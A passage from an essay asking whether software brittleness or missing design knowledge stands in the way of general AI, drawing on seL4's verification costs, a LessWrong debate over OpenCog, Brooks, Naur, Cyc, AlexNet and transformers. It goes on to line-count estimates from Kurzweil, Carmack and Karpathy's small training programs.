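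If the total effort needed to write a program grows as the square of its size, each new line takes twice as much effort once the program has doubled in size, but if effort grows as size to the power 1.2, each new line takes only about 15 percent more. Nobody records the hours that people spend on Linux, so we can't tell from these figures which is closer. But they are evidence against the idea that changes become unmanageable somewhere below 40 million lines.

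Some developers work directly on reducing complexity. Kuninori Morimoto, for example, made the most changes in Linux 6.19 through a major reorganisation of the sound code. But Linux is a fairly easy case, because it grows mostly by adding drivers, which have little to do with one another. A program whose new parts all had to work with the old ones might decay much faster.

### What it cost to prove a kernel correct

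Tests, reviews and years of use all leave some errors behind. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of them. The proofs that Parnas had seen by 1985 covered fewer than 500 lines of code. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof for a complete kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. The kernel is small because drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers about 7,500 of those lines and leaves out the code that starts the machine.

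The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what the kernel must do in response to each request from a program. An executable specification adds the data structures and methods, and the C code is what runs. The team proved that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. So no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with a malformed request. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the compiler and the unproved code are correct.

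Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every operation. For example, the kernel keeps lists in which each item points to the next and previous items. One invariant is that going one step forward and then one step back always returns to the same item. The team had to prove that nothing in the kernel could break this, including code that has nothing to do with lists. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of them complicated. Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another kind of processor had revealed 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144, many of them simple typing errors, and some of the defects could have crashed the kernel.

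The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would take 6. Dividing 20 person-years by 8,700 lines and multiplying by a million gives about 2,300 person-years for a million lines, if effort grows only in proportion to size. The table shows how much depends on that assumption:

| Person-years for seL4's proof | Cost grows in proportion to size | As size to the power 1.2 | As the square of size |
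|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (whole effort) | 2,300 | 5,900 | 264,000 |
| 11 (without the reusable tools) | 1,300 | 3,300 | 145,000 |
| 6 (expected for a similar kernel) | 690 | 1,800 | 79,000 |

Invariants are a reason to doubt the proportional column, because every operation has to preserve every invariant. If a kernel ten times the size had ten times as many operations and ten times as many invariants, there would be a hundred times as many combinations to check, although many would be trivial.

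The team's experience with changes supports the same conclusion. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But adding a faster way for programs to reply to one another broke assumptions throughout the kernel, even though it changed less than 5 percent of the code. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original effort. The proof was brittle to change, although the finished program is among the least brittle anyone has built.

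### Proofs written by AI, and what they can't supply

Proof-writing suits AI systems well because a small, trusted program can check each step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. In 2025 and 2026, language models became much better at writing machine-checked proofs about programs and mathematics, which reduces the most laborious part of verification. By the proportional estimate, proving all 31.4 million lines of code in Linux would take about 72,000 person-years, or 24 years of full-time work by everyone who contributed to version 7.3. If AI systems did nine tenths of the work, those people would need a little over two years. That fraction is made up, and the saving on a whole operating system is hard to predict from success on shorter programs. The proof would also fail wherever Linux has a bug, so somebody would have to fix the bugs along the way. In the first stage of the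 seL4 proof, the team made about 500 changes to its two specifications, around half of them because of bugs.

However easy proofs become to produce, somebody still has to decide what to prove. Klein and colleagues acknowledged a cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They answered that the specification was a third as long as the C code and easier to think about, so people were more likely to notice its mistakes. That is a good answer for a kernel, because its designers can say exactly what should happen when a program asks for more memory. It also works for parts of an AI system. A programmer could specify the training code for the one-weight network and prove that it always moves *w* against the slope. But nobody has such a specification for a large network that gives medical advice, so Parnas's objection to proofs still applies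 there.

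## Is the obstacle the tools or the understanding of the design?

If nobody has built a general AI because nobody knows how to design one, then better programming languages, tests and proofs would make little difference, however brittle software is.

Two commenters argued about this in 2011 under Alexander Kruel's post *Ben Goertzel on Charity* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Kruel had asked Goertzel which charity he would give 100,000 dollars to, and Goertzel chose OpenCog, the open-source general AI project he had helped to found. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) mentions one part of OpenCog's design, a system for reasoning with both logic and probabilities, which worked alongside several other AI methods.

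### Airplanes and Neolithic tools

One commenter, who claimed to know something about software but not much about AI, doubted that anyone could build a general AI in a few years. Even with the right general idea, the commenter argued, using the software tools of the day would be like building a working airplane with Neolithic tools. The commenter called software "too brittle and unscalable" and said nobody knew when or whether that would improve. This is close to Lanier's complaint, but the commenter explicitly supposes that the designers already have the right idea.

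Another commenter objected that we understand both airplanes and Neolithic tools, but not the design of a general AI. The commenter added that people who predict building one will take 300 years are only reporting how difficult the problem feels.

The objection is a good one. We know that stone tools can't make an airplane because we know what an airplane needs, such as a light engine with precisely machined parts. Nobody can write a similar list for a general AI. Even the airplane example is less clear than it looks. Otto Lilienthal built his gliders in the 1890s mostly from willow and cotton cloth. Neolithic people had wood, cord and woven linen, but no design for a glider. With Lilienthal's drawings they might conceivably have made one, though they could never have made an engine with their tools.

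But people can sometimes tell that their tools are inadequate without having a complete design. If every possible general AI needed a billion lines of hand-written code in which everything depended on everything else, the sceptic would be right, whatever the details. The objection therefore leaves open how small the program could be. (The programmer John Carmack has guessed at tens of thousands of lines.)

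The sceptic replied that OpenCog could succeed only if a general AI simple enough for present methods existed and the team also had the right idea of how to build it. Both seemed improbable, especially the second. The objector pointed out that this was a different argument, and it is. We can write the chance of success as

P(success) = P(right design) × P(tools are good enough, given the right design)

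The sceptic first argued that the tools had only a tiny chance of sufficing, even with the right design, but ended up relying mainly on the low chance of finding that design. If the chance of a right design is 1 percent and the tools would then suffice 90 percent of the time, the project has a 0.9 percent chance of success. Swapping the two figures gives the same result. A donor deciding whether to support OpenCog needs only this overall chance, but someone choosing between work on programming tools and work on theories of intelligence needs to know which factor is small.

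### The comparison with P ≠ NP

The sceptic then offered what might be a better analogy, in which somebody announces that they are going to find an elementary proof that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve reasonably quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check reasonably quickly. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A short proof from known results might exist, but the history of failed attempts is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises one. The sceptic thought practical experience similarly suggested, without proving, that present software tools were inadequate for a general AI.

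The analogy justifies doubting the announcement, but it doesn't show that the tools are at fault, because failed attempts can have other explanations. It also understates what mathematicians know about the limits of their tools. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that a whole family of proof techniques cannot settle the question, and others have since found similar barriers. Nobody has a comparable result about programming languages and general AI.

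An OpenCog developer asked what "magical software engineering tools" the sceptic wanted that people couldn't build with existing ones. The sceptic answered that anybody who knew would already be making money from the idea. That is fair, but the developer had a point, because programmers use each generation of tools to build the next, as smiths did with metal tools. A claim about today's tools can therefore go out of date quickly.

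### Evolution had no insights

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter asked what new insights OpenCog had, saying it couldn't succeed without any. Somebody replied that evolution had produced intelligence without any capacity for insight, so enough hard work might succeed without much understanding, particularly with machine learning tools.

Evolution's search took over three billion years, so its success doesn't prove that people can carry out the same kind of search. Searches for much simpler things can be quick. *MIRI's Approach*, an essay from a research institute concerned with AI safety, describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to produce a circuit with a regular oscillating signal by having a computer vary the design and keep the better versions. One solution didn't use the built-in capacitors, which a human designer would have considered essential. It worked as a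 radio and picked up a signal from computers nearby. The search worked without a theory of oscillators, but because the circuit relied on that signal, it might have stopped working in another room.

In November 2010, a group of researchers planned to simulate thousands of artificial animals with slightly different brains and keep the best. Goertzel (2010), in *Making Minds from Memristors?*, liked their new hardware but did not expect this approach to produce a general AI. He thought it very naive to expect a good cognitive architecture (the overall arrangement of a mind's parts) to emerge from such simple experiments, and he thought designing one would be a major undertaking even on better machines.

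The remark about evolution looks stronger now than he might have expected. Training a neural network is also a search, but a much more efficient one than evolution, because the training code uses the slope of the error to work out which way to move each weight. People have to understand the search well enough to set it up, but not what it finds. The "design" that the objector says is missing could therefore be a complete account of a mind or just a method for training one, and the method may be far easier to discover.

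### How much can better tools save?

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential complexity belongs to the problem, such as the 80,000 rules that Canada's payroll system had to apply. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as having to specify the memory location of each employee's wage. Anderson (2000) clarified in lecture notes on the essay that "accidental" here doesn't mean "by chance". Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

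His reason was arithmetic. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental, and perfect tools reduce that part to nothing, the essential fraction 1 − *a* is still there. The work goes faster by at most

1 / (1 − a)

times. Real tools only speed up the accidental part, so they achieve less:

| Accidental share of the work | Gain from perfect tools | Gain if tools make the accidental part 10 times faster |
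|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |

Removing accidental complexity could raise productivity tenfold only if it accounted for at least nine tenths of the work, and Anderson reports that Brooks thought the share was much smaller. *Against essential and accidental complexity*, a critique of Brooks's essay, takes him to mean that at least half of the complexity is essential, so all future tools together could at most double productivity.

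Brooks thought the biggest gains in the past had come from removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages let a programmer write `pay = hours * rate` instead of instructions for moving numbers around in memory, and most observers credited them with making programmers at least five times as productive. By Brooks's own formula, at least four fifths of the earlier work must have been accidental. But a programmer in 1950 might well have thought keeping track of memory was part of the job. People often recognise a difficulty as accidental only after a tool has removed it, so estimates of how much remains are not very reliable.

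Kurzweil's figures fit the prediction fairly well. A doubling every six years comes to about 3.2 times in a decade, from all developments combined.

The formula also assumes that the task stays the same. With better tools, people can attempt things that were too laborious before, or solve a problem in a way that avoids part of the specification. Brooks thought the hard part of programming was specifying, designing and testing the concepts. A team that trains a network to translate doesn't write down the grammar of either language, so it skips much of that hard part. We could call this a tenfold gain that he didn't foresee, or conclude that the grammar rules were accidental all along. Either way, his limit on tools for writing programs is weak evidence about how fast people can develop programs that learn.

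### Programs that live in their makers' heads

Peter Naur, who had co-edited the report of the 1968 conference, gave another reason why tools might not be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Programmers who have this theory can explain which real-world activity each part of the program corresponds to, justify its design, and see how to fit in something new.

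Naur described a group that had written a good compiler for a programming language, and a second group that wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the complete program, extensive notes on the design, and personal advice from the original programmers. Even so, they proposed several major additions that ignored facilities discussed at length in the notes, and their patches would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers noticed this immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the accumulated additions had made it useless.

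In another case, a company sold a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full-time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge of the system and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had full documentation and guidance but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

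*Theory of a program* quotes Naur's conclusion that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. For example, a dead payroll system might keep paying everyone correctly until the tax rules changed and nobody knew how to update it. A new team can revive a dead program only by rebuilding its theory.

If this is right, change brittleness depends on who maintains a program as well as on how many parts it has. Linux fits this view, since its experienced maintainers review what newcomers write, much as the first compiler group did. But Naur's evidence is a few cases, and that group may have been too fond of its own design to judge the alternatives fairly.

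Naur also claimed that nobody could write down the whole theory, even in principle. Dave, in *Dave's Paper Notes*, considers this Naur's most contentious point, and defends it by comparing a program to a board game. A rule book can explain strategies, but reading it is no substitute for playing against experienced players. This shows that practice helps, but not that text could never be enough. Naur's own reason was that programmers have to recognise similarities between situations, and people can't reduce these to criteria, just as they can't for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. He was right that this knowledge is hard to write as rules. But computers can acquire it without them, as neural networks now recognise faces very well although nobody ever wrote down satisfactory criteria.

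His argument supports the objector on LessWrong if the general AI is written by hand. A team needs the theory before it can write the program well, and no team has a theory of general intelligence. A team that trains a network needs a theory only of the training code, because its members don't edit the weights by hand.

### OpenCog after its deadline

The sceptic had found a milestone on OpenCog's roadmap that read "2019-2021: Full-On Human Level AGI". Developers defended the date in the thread. One of them, who worked on the project in Hong Kong, wrote that the design needed no major conceptual breakthroughs and was unlikely to take more than 20 years with adequate funding.

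*Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) reports that Goertzel was then using OpenCog to control game characters in virtual worlds. The developers also mentioned a virtual pet and a small robot in a Chinese laboratory. The roadmap period ended without a human-level AI from OpenCog or anyone else. Goertzel carried on, and TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from 2020 or later, lists him as head of the OpenCog Foundation and says he led the software team behind the humanoid robot Sophia. In 2023 he and his colleagues described a new version, OpenCog Hyperon, which they were rewriting mostly from scratch on similar cognitive principles.

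Some of the project's problems were ordinary software problems. According to the thread under Kruel's post, programmers had written some features of an earlier system so hastily for commercial contracts that rewriting them was easier than reusing them. One developer admitted that the interface for outside programmers was "really tough to understand and use". A would-be volunteer downloaded the code in November 2009, thought it looked mostly empty and gave up. The developers answered that the core had always worked on its own and that they helped people who asked.

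None of this shows that the design was right and the tools were the obstacle. The first airplanes flew, though badly, and a correct design built with poor tools should likewise produce a slow, unreliable program that can still learn a wide range of tasks. OpenCog's virtual pet was not such a program. Goertzel has argued that the parts of a mind have to work together before they show much intelligence, in which case an unfinished system would look unimpressive even if its design were correct. He may be right, but then the lack of results isn't evidence against the tools either.

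A lack of money may also explain OpenCog's failure. Apart from the Hong Kong team, which had a two-year grant, most developers could contribute only through contracts loosely related to the project. The failure is therefore good evidence against the roadmap's date but only moderate evidence against its design.

### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is a better test because it had far more money and time. Lenat led it from 1984 until his death in 2023, so a team that had the theory was in charge throughout. According to Yuxi Liu's history of the project (2025), Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to produce about 30 million assertions, or about 7 dollars per assertion. The dollar total is somewhat more than the FBI spent on the Virtual Case File.

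If bad tools had been the main obstacle, Cyc should have become harder to extend as it grew. The team did run into this danger, because a large collection of facts soon contradicts itself. For example, there are no vampires, but Dracula is a vampire. The team divided the assertions into contexts, such as everyday life or a particular novel, that only had to be consistent internally. This kind of modularity let the collection keep growing. Lenat estimated in 1995 that the project had produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and Liu's totals give 15,000 over the whole period. The two figures may count different things, but they don't suggest that the work was slowing down.

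They don't suggest that it was getting much faster either, although computers and programming tools improved enormously in those decades. Deciding what is true about the world and how to express it was essential work in Brooks's sense, and better tools did little to speed it up. Cyc also did not reach the stage that was supposed to make the plan practical, when it would have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading.

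Cyc's design failed more clearly than the tools did. Its software kept running with tens of millions of assertions, and customers found uses for it. Cyc's defenders can say that nobody knows how many assertions would have been enough. But common sense may depend on the sort of similarity that Naur thought people couldn't express as rules, in which case no number of rules would have been enough.

### What changed with AlexNet

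In deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, better tools sometimes determined whether an idea worked. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in a competition to identify objects in photographs. Its five best guesses did not include the right answer for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

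Much of the design was old. Yann LeCun's group had trained a similar but much smaller network to read handwritten digits in 1989. Krizhevsky and his colleagues added some newer ideas, but they also had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics processors. A graphics processor does thousands of similar calculations at once, because it has to colour many pixels. Since 2007, a programming system called CUDA had made it much easier to use these chips for other calculations. Krizhevsky wrote fast CUDA code for the network, and training took five or six days. On hardware a tenth as fast, each attempt would have taken about two months.

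The other important tool was automatic differentiation, which works out the slopes that training needs. Take a network with two weights, *w* and *v*, which multiplies an input of 2 by both. If the right output is 6, the computer calculates the error in small steps:

1. a = 2w
2. b = v × a
3. m = b − 6
4. L = m²

It then goes backwards through the steps, multiplying by the slope of each one. The slope of L with respect to *m* is 2m. Subtracting 6 doesn't change the slope, so it is also 2m for *b*. For *a* it is 2m × v, and for *w* it is 2m × v × 2. If both weights are 1, then *m* is −4 and the slope for *w* is −16, the same as in the network with one weight.

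The same procedure works for billions of weights. It lets a researcher add a layer by changing a few lines of code. Otherwise, the researcher would have to derive new formulas by hand and write code for them, and a mistake might only make the network learn slightly worse, which is hard to notice. This is a good example of removing accidental complexity. It also helped people with the essential part, by making it easier to try out designs.

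Brooks wrote in 1986 that he could hardly see how image recognition would make any appreciable difference to programming. But the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, persuaded companies to invest in neural networks and the tools for training them, and that work led to language models that write code.

### Could a team in 2011 have built a transformer?

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. For each word in a text, the network calculates how relevant every other word is and combines information from the words accordingly. To separate tools from understanding, we can imagine giving that paper to a good team in 2011.

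The team would have had the basic software. CUDA was four years old, and Theano, which researchers in Montreal had presented in 2010, could already do automatic differentiation and run the result on graphics processors. Several of the paper's techniques were still unknown, such as a better rule for choosing the size of each training step (2014) and connections that let information skip over a layer (2015). But each takes only a few lines of code once someone has explained it.

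The cards that trained AlexNet could have trained Vaswani and colleagues' translation models, but slowly. Vaswani and colleagues trained their smaller model in 12 hours on eight graphics processors and their larger one in three and a half days. They estimated that each processor did 9.5 trillion operations a second. The AlexNet cards could do about 1.6 trillion at best, so eight of them, running at close to full speed, would have needed about three days for the smaller model and three weeks for the larger one. Training the smaller model's 65 million weights, at 16 bytes each, took about 1 gigabyte of memory, and each AlexNet card had 3. The larger model needed about 3.4 gigabytes, so the team would have had to split it between cards, as Krizhevsky and his colleagues did with AlexNet.

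A good team could therefore very probably have built the translation model in 2011. People lacked the design, which supports the objector. But in 2017 the transformer was only a better way of translating and analysing sentences. Its importance for general AI became clear when researchers trained much larger versions on much more text. One of these, GPT-3 (2020), had 175 billion weights and took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. Ten thousand of the 2011 cards would have needed more than seven months at full speed, or about two years at a more realistic third of that speed. Just holding the weights and the other stored numbers would have taken over 900 cards. No software existed for training one network on thousands of graphics processors, some of which would have failed every day. The sceptic's complaint about the tools would therefore have been largely correct for training GPT-3 in 2011.

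The tools also helped people find the design. Vaswani and colleagues tried more than a dozen variants of their network. Eighteen runs of 12 hours take nine days, but would have taken almost two months on the older cards. A team with slower tools would probably have tried fewer variants and learned less about which features mattered.

Brooks believed that a larger program necessarily has more distinct elements, and that its complexity therefore grows faster than its size. This is much less true of a transformer. GPT-3 has 96 layers of nearly the same form, twice as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Running it took a lot of new engineering, but in the code that describes the network, the number of layers is a single value that a programmer can change from 48 to 96.

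## How much of a general AI has to be written by hand?

The brittleness argument assumes that a general AI needs a far larger program than anyone has yet built. Some people have supposed that a program comparable to the human brain would take trillions of lines of code. One trillion lines would be 500 times as many as Google had in 2016. Kurzweil thought an estimate in the trillions was far too high, partly because of his own estimate of how much information it takes to specify a brain in nature.

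### Kurzweil's estimate from the genome

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical units, each of one of four kinds. Recording the kind takes two bits, so the whole genome takes

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil rounds the information in the human genome up to 800 million bytes. In his Edge essay, he wrote that only 23 million bytes of useful information remain after removing redundancies, such as the Alu sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. That is less than Microsoft Word. He didn't convert the figure into lines of code in the essay. A line of source code has very roughly 40 characters, at one byte each, so 23 million bytes would be about 575,000 lines. Linux has more than fifty times as many.

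Kurzweil's figure has varied. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he gave 12 million bytes. By 2010, according to a press report that Myers quotes in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he gave 50 million bytes for the whole genome and about half of that for the brain, which he equated with a million lines of code.

The way he reached these figures is also doubtful. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil said that "routine data compression" shrinks the genome about 30 to 1. But even the best special-purpose programs save only about a fifth on human DNA. The copies of Alu have each picked up different mutations, and a compressed file has to record those differences to restore the original exactly. So 23 million bytes is a guess about how much of the genome matters. The guess isn't absurd, because much of our DNA seems to do very little. Geneticists often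 estimate that natural selection preserves around a tenth of it, which would be 80 million bytes.

The conversion into lines has a problem too, because it compares a compressed genome with uncompressed code. Source code is full of repeated words, and ordinary compression programs shrink it to roughly a fifth of its size. A fairer rate might therefore be 8 bytes per line instead of 40, which makes every estimate five times larger:

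| What counts as useful | Bytes | Lines at 40 bytes | Lines at 8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2002 | 12 million | 300,000 | 1.5 million |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 23 million | 575,000 | 2.9 million |
| Kurzweil, 2010 (brain only) | 25 million | 625,000 | 3.1 million |
| A tenth of the genome | 80 million | 2 million | 10 million |
| The whole genome | 800 million | 20 million | 100 million |

Even the highest figure, 100 million lines, is only about three times the size of Linux and one ten-thousandth of a trillion lines. Kurzweil's bad compression therefore has little effect on his conclusion. If the genome is the right thing to measure, the program that specifies a brain is within the size range of software people have already written.

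### What the genome leaves out

PZ Myers, a biologist, thought the genome was the wrong thing to measure. He argued that the genome is the data and that the program is the development of the whole organism, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Biologists learned how it helps control cell growth by experimenting on it and the proteins it interacts with. They could not have worked this out from its sequence alone. Myers concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain out of the genome.

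Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain that way. He wanted to study working brains and copy their methods, and he cited the genome only as evidence that the design was of manageable size. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it. His example was an Intel processor, whose transistor count does not show that operating systems and computer games are simple. Someone who programmed a perfect imitation of the processor would still not have the game *Halo: Reach*.

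The analogy is good, but it needs some care. A short program can produce an enormous output, such as a billion digits of pi. The program is then a short description of that output. If an output has no short description, the extra information must have come from somewhere else. The information in *Halo* came from a team of programmers. A brain's information could have come from several sources, which differ in how much work they would leave for somebody writing a general AI.

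One source is chemistry. The genome gives the order of the amino acids in a protein, and physics then folds the chain into a shape. Anyone who simulated this would have to supply the physics. The basic laws are short, but following every atom in a growing body would be far too slow, so the simulation would need shortcuts that somebody would have to discover. Myers called protein folding an essential first step that nobody had solved. By the end of 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins very accurately. AlphaFold is a trained neural network, so most of that shortcut consists of learned weights rather than hand-written rules. Myers also correctly predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to derive all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence.

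Another source is experience. Kurzweil claimed that the genome limits the information in a brain before it interacts with its environment. Steven Novella, a neurologist, objected in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* that no brain exists without such interaction. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, depth perception needs two working eyes, and the areas that control movement need a body that pushes against gravity. This is a strong objection to treating the genome as a complete description of a brain, but a weak one to the claim that the written part of a general AI could be small, because a neural network can also get this kind of information from data instead of handwritten code.

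They also disagreed about repetition in the brain. Kurzweil pointed out that the cerebellum, which helps us with tasks such as catching a ball, repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Novella replied that each copy has its own meaningful pattern of connections. Myers said that each of the cortex's pyramidal neurons is unique, and that the genome does not specify the differences between them.

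If Myers is right about that, the differences must come from chance, the rest of the body or experience. Kurzweil largely agreed. He estimated that the brain's connections contain a million times more information than the genome, and thought they start out partly random and then organise themselves. An artificial neural network's weights also usually start out random, and training then organises them. So this part of the dispute gives little support to the idea that somebody would have to write each connection by hand.

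The chemistry is harder to dismiss, because some of what goes on inside a neuron may matter for thinking. If it does, a program that copied the brain's methods would need extra code for it, and nobody knows how much. But a programmer may be able to leave out nearly all of the chemistry, as aircraft designers left out feathers.

### A short program can still be hard to find

We can't infer from this how long it would take to write the program. A single 40-byte line of code is one of 2^320 possible strings, or about 10^96, so nobody could find it by trying them all. For 23 million bytes, the number of possible strings has about 55 million digits.

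Programmers don't search blindly, and Kurzweil expected the brain to guide them. In 2001 he predicted that the software for human-level AI would take until around 2030. Myers complained that Kurzweil had no basis for choosing any date, because he had no measure of how much people already knew about the brain or how much they still needed to know. That seems right. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but we can't get a date from that rate without knowing how much growth is needed.

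Novella added that some problems get harder as people solve them. The last tenth of the genome project was about as hard as the first, so faster machines allowed it to finish early. But with other problems, he suggested, each further 1 percent of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before, which would cancel out exponential progress in the tools. His example was speech recognition, whose accuracy had improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. That example is weaker now, because speech recognition improved a great deal in the following decade, once developers switched to deep neural networks. His general point still holds, since nobody could have predicted the date of that switch by extending a graph.

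### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, gave a much lower estimate on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in 2022. He said the code for a general AI would likely be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code", which one person could conceivably write, unlike a new web browser or operating system. At 40 bytes per line, 50,000 lines would take up 2 million bytes, less than a tenth of Kurzweil's figure for the genome.

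He was counting only the code that does the learning. The system would also need many graphics processors, a great deal of data, and probably fewer than six undiscovered key insights, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. The result would behave like a person or an animal, and people could then teach it to do any job that a person does through a computer. He guessed that running it would take thousands of graphics processors and might cost 1,000 dollars an hour at first.

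Carmack reasoned from the previous decade of machine learning, in which fairly simple ideas had produced large gains. He admitted that his prediction was "incredibly hubristic" and that nobody could be certain about any of it. The inference is reasonable but risky, since past advances were simple partly because researchers find simple ideas first. He also thought that the networks of 2022 lacked lifelong learning and long-term memory, and nobody can know how much code these will take until someone works out how to build them.

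He expected people to find, in hindsight, that the missing ideas were already in old papers. Researchers had given up on some of them because they didn't work when tried "with 12 neurons". If he is right, the search is harder in one way, because the right 50,000 lines can look like a failure until somebody runs them on a large enough computer.

### Complexity that nobody programs

In his Edge essay replying to Lanier, Kurzweil also argued that programs don't have to become much more complex, and therefore more brittle, to imitate a brain. Developers in his own field, pattern recognition, used self-organising methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms. These can make a system more complex "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems". He added that these methods were not an easy short cut.

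This might work because programmers don't have to keep track of how the weights in a network interact. A programmer who adds a rule to a large collection has to think about how it might interact with the others, and sooner or later misses something, which was Parnas's complaint about expert systems. During training, the computer works out how each weight affects the error of the whole network, given the current values of all the other weights.

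Kurzweil's own speech recognition system combined learning with some expert rules. His company recorded and labelled thousands of hours of speech, and the program adjusted its own settings whenever it made a mistake. Once the system had learned, the company could copy it to any customer's computer.

This is good evidence that self-organising methods reduce the amount of hand-written code. It is weaker evidence that they remove brittleness, because training only corrects errors on the examples it has. Kurzweil also said, as praise, that these methods can produce behaviour the designer cannot predict. Parnas disliked something similar in rule-based programs.

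### Counting the lines

Language models are now the best test of how much code people have to write. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has published several small programs that train them. The smallest is a single file of 200 lines. *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs* gives its release date as 12 February 2026. Karpathy wrote in *microgpt* that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency".

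The program reads a list of 32,000 names and learns to predict each letter from the letters before it. Its 200 lines do the following:

1. Load the names and turn each letter into a number.
2. Define a small transformer, which takes those numbers and gives a probability for each possible next letter.
3. Measure how wrong the probabilities were.
4. Work out the slope for each weight by automatic differentiation, which the file also contains.
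5. Move the weights a little, and repeat.
6. After training, produce new names one letter at a time.

The program contains no rule that a *q* usually comes before a *u*, or that many girls' names end in *a*. Patterns like these end up in the weights, which number 4,192 according to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*. Someone writing a name generator in the 1980s might have coded them by hand.

Karpathy's larger programs do more useful work. The two main files of *nanoGPT* have about 300 lines each and can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in about four days on eight graphics processors. Willison (2025) describes a later program, *nanochat*, which trains a simple chatbot and provides a web page for talking to it. It has about 8,000 lines, and a training run takes four hours and costs about $100.

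| Program | Lines | Weights | Code at 40 bytes per line | Weights at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | 4,192 | 8 kilobytes | 8 kilobytes |
| nanoGPT | 600 | 124 million | 24 kilobytes | 248 megabytes |
| nanochat | 8,000 | about 560 million | 320 kilobytes | 1.1 gigabytes |

The code and the weights are the same size in microgpt, but in nanoGPT the weights are about 10,000 times larger than the code. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, and some newer models have about a trillion weights, which would take up two terabytes. Two terabytes of source code would be 50 billion lines, or 25 times Google's codebase in 2016.

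The comparison exaggerates how much the weights contain. Developers can often round each weight to half a byte with little loss, which reduces two terabytes to 500 gigabytes. A single weight also matters less than a line of code, since changing one at random usually makes no noticeable difference. But even if the weights contained a thousand times less than their size suggests, two terabytes would still correspond to 50 million lines of code that nobody had to write.

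### What the small programs leave out

Karpathy's remark about efficiency is true, but most of the code is there for efficiency. The 200-line program does its arithmetic one number at a time in Python, a convenient but slow language. Carmack mentioned that loops of this kind can be thousands or even a million times slower than the same work on a graphics processor. If such a program did ten million operations per second, it would need about a billion years to do the 3.1 × 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3.

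Larger trainers therefore rely on software that other people wrote. Telmo Menezes made this point in *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022), an online discussion of Carmack's estimate. He partly agreed with Carmack, but said that a few lines of Python draw on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines were in the Linux kernel. Karpathy's chatbot program, for example, uses PyTorch, a library for training neural networks that has more than a million lines of code. It also has a 2,004-line file that records the exact versions of the packages it depends on.

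Whether to count this code depends on which part of the brittleness argument we are testing. The code already exists, and many other people use and repair it, so it doesn't add to the work of writing a general AI. It still increases the amount of code that has to work, because an error in PyTorch can spoil a training run even if the 8,000 lines on top of it are perfect.

AI companies also have to write a lot that Karpathy could leave out:

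- **Data processing.** The list of names comes ready to use, with one name on each line. A company that collects web pages has to strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates and decide which pages are worth keeping.
- **Cluster software.** A large model doesn't fit on one graphics processor. Programmers have to divide it among thousands of them, keep them all busy, and save the weights regularly so that a broken machine doesn't ruin weeks of work.
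- **Evaluation.** Researchers need to know whether a change helped, so they write tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and safety, along with software to run and mark them.
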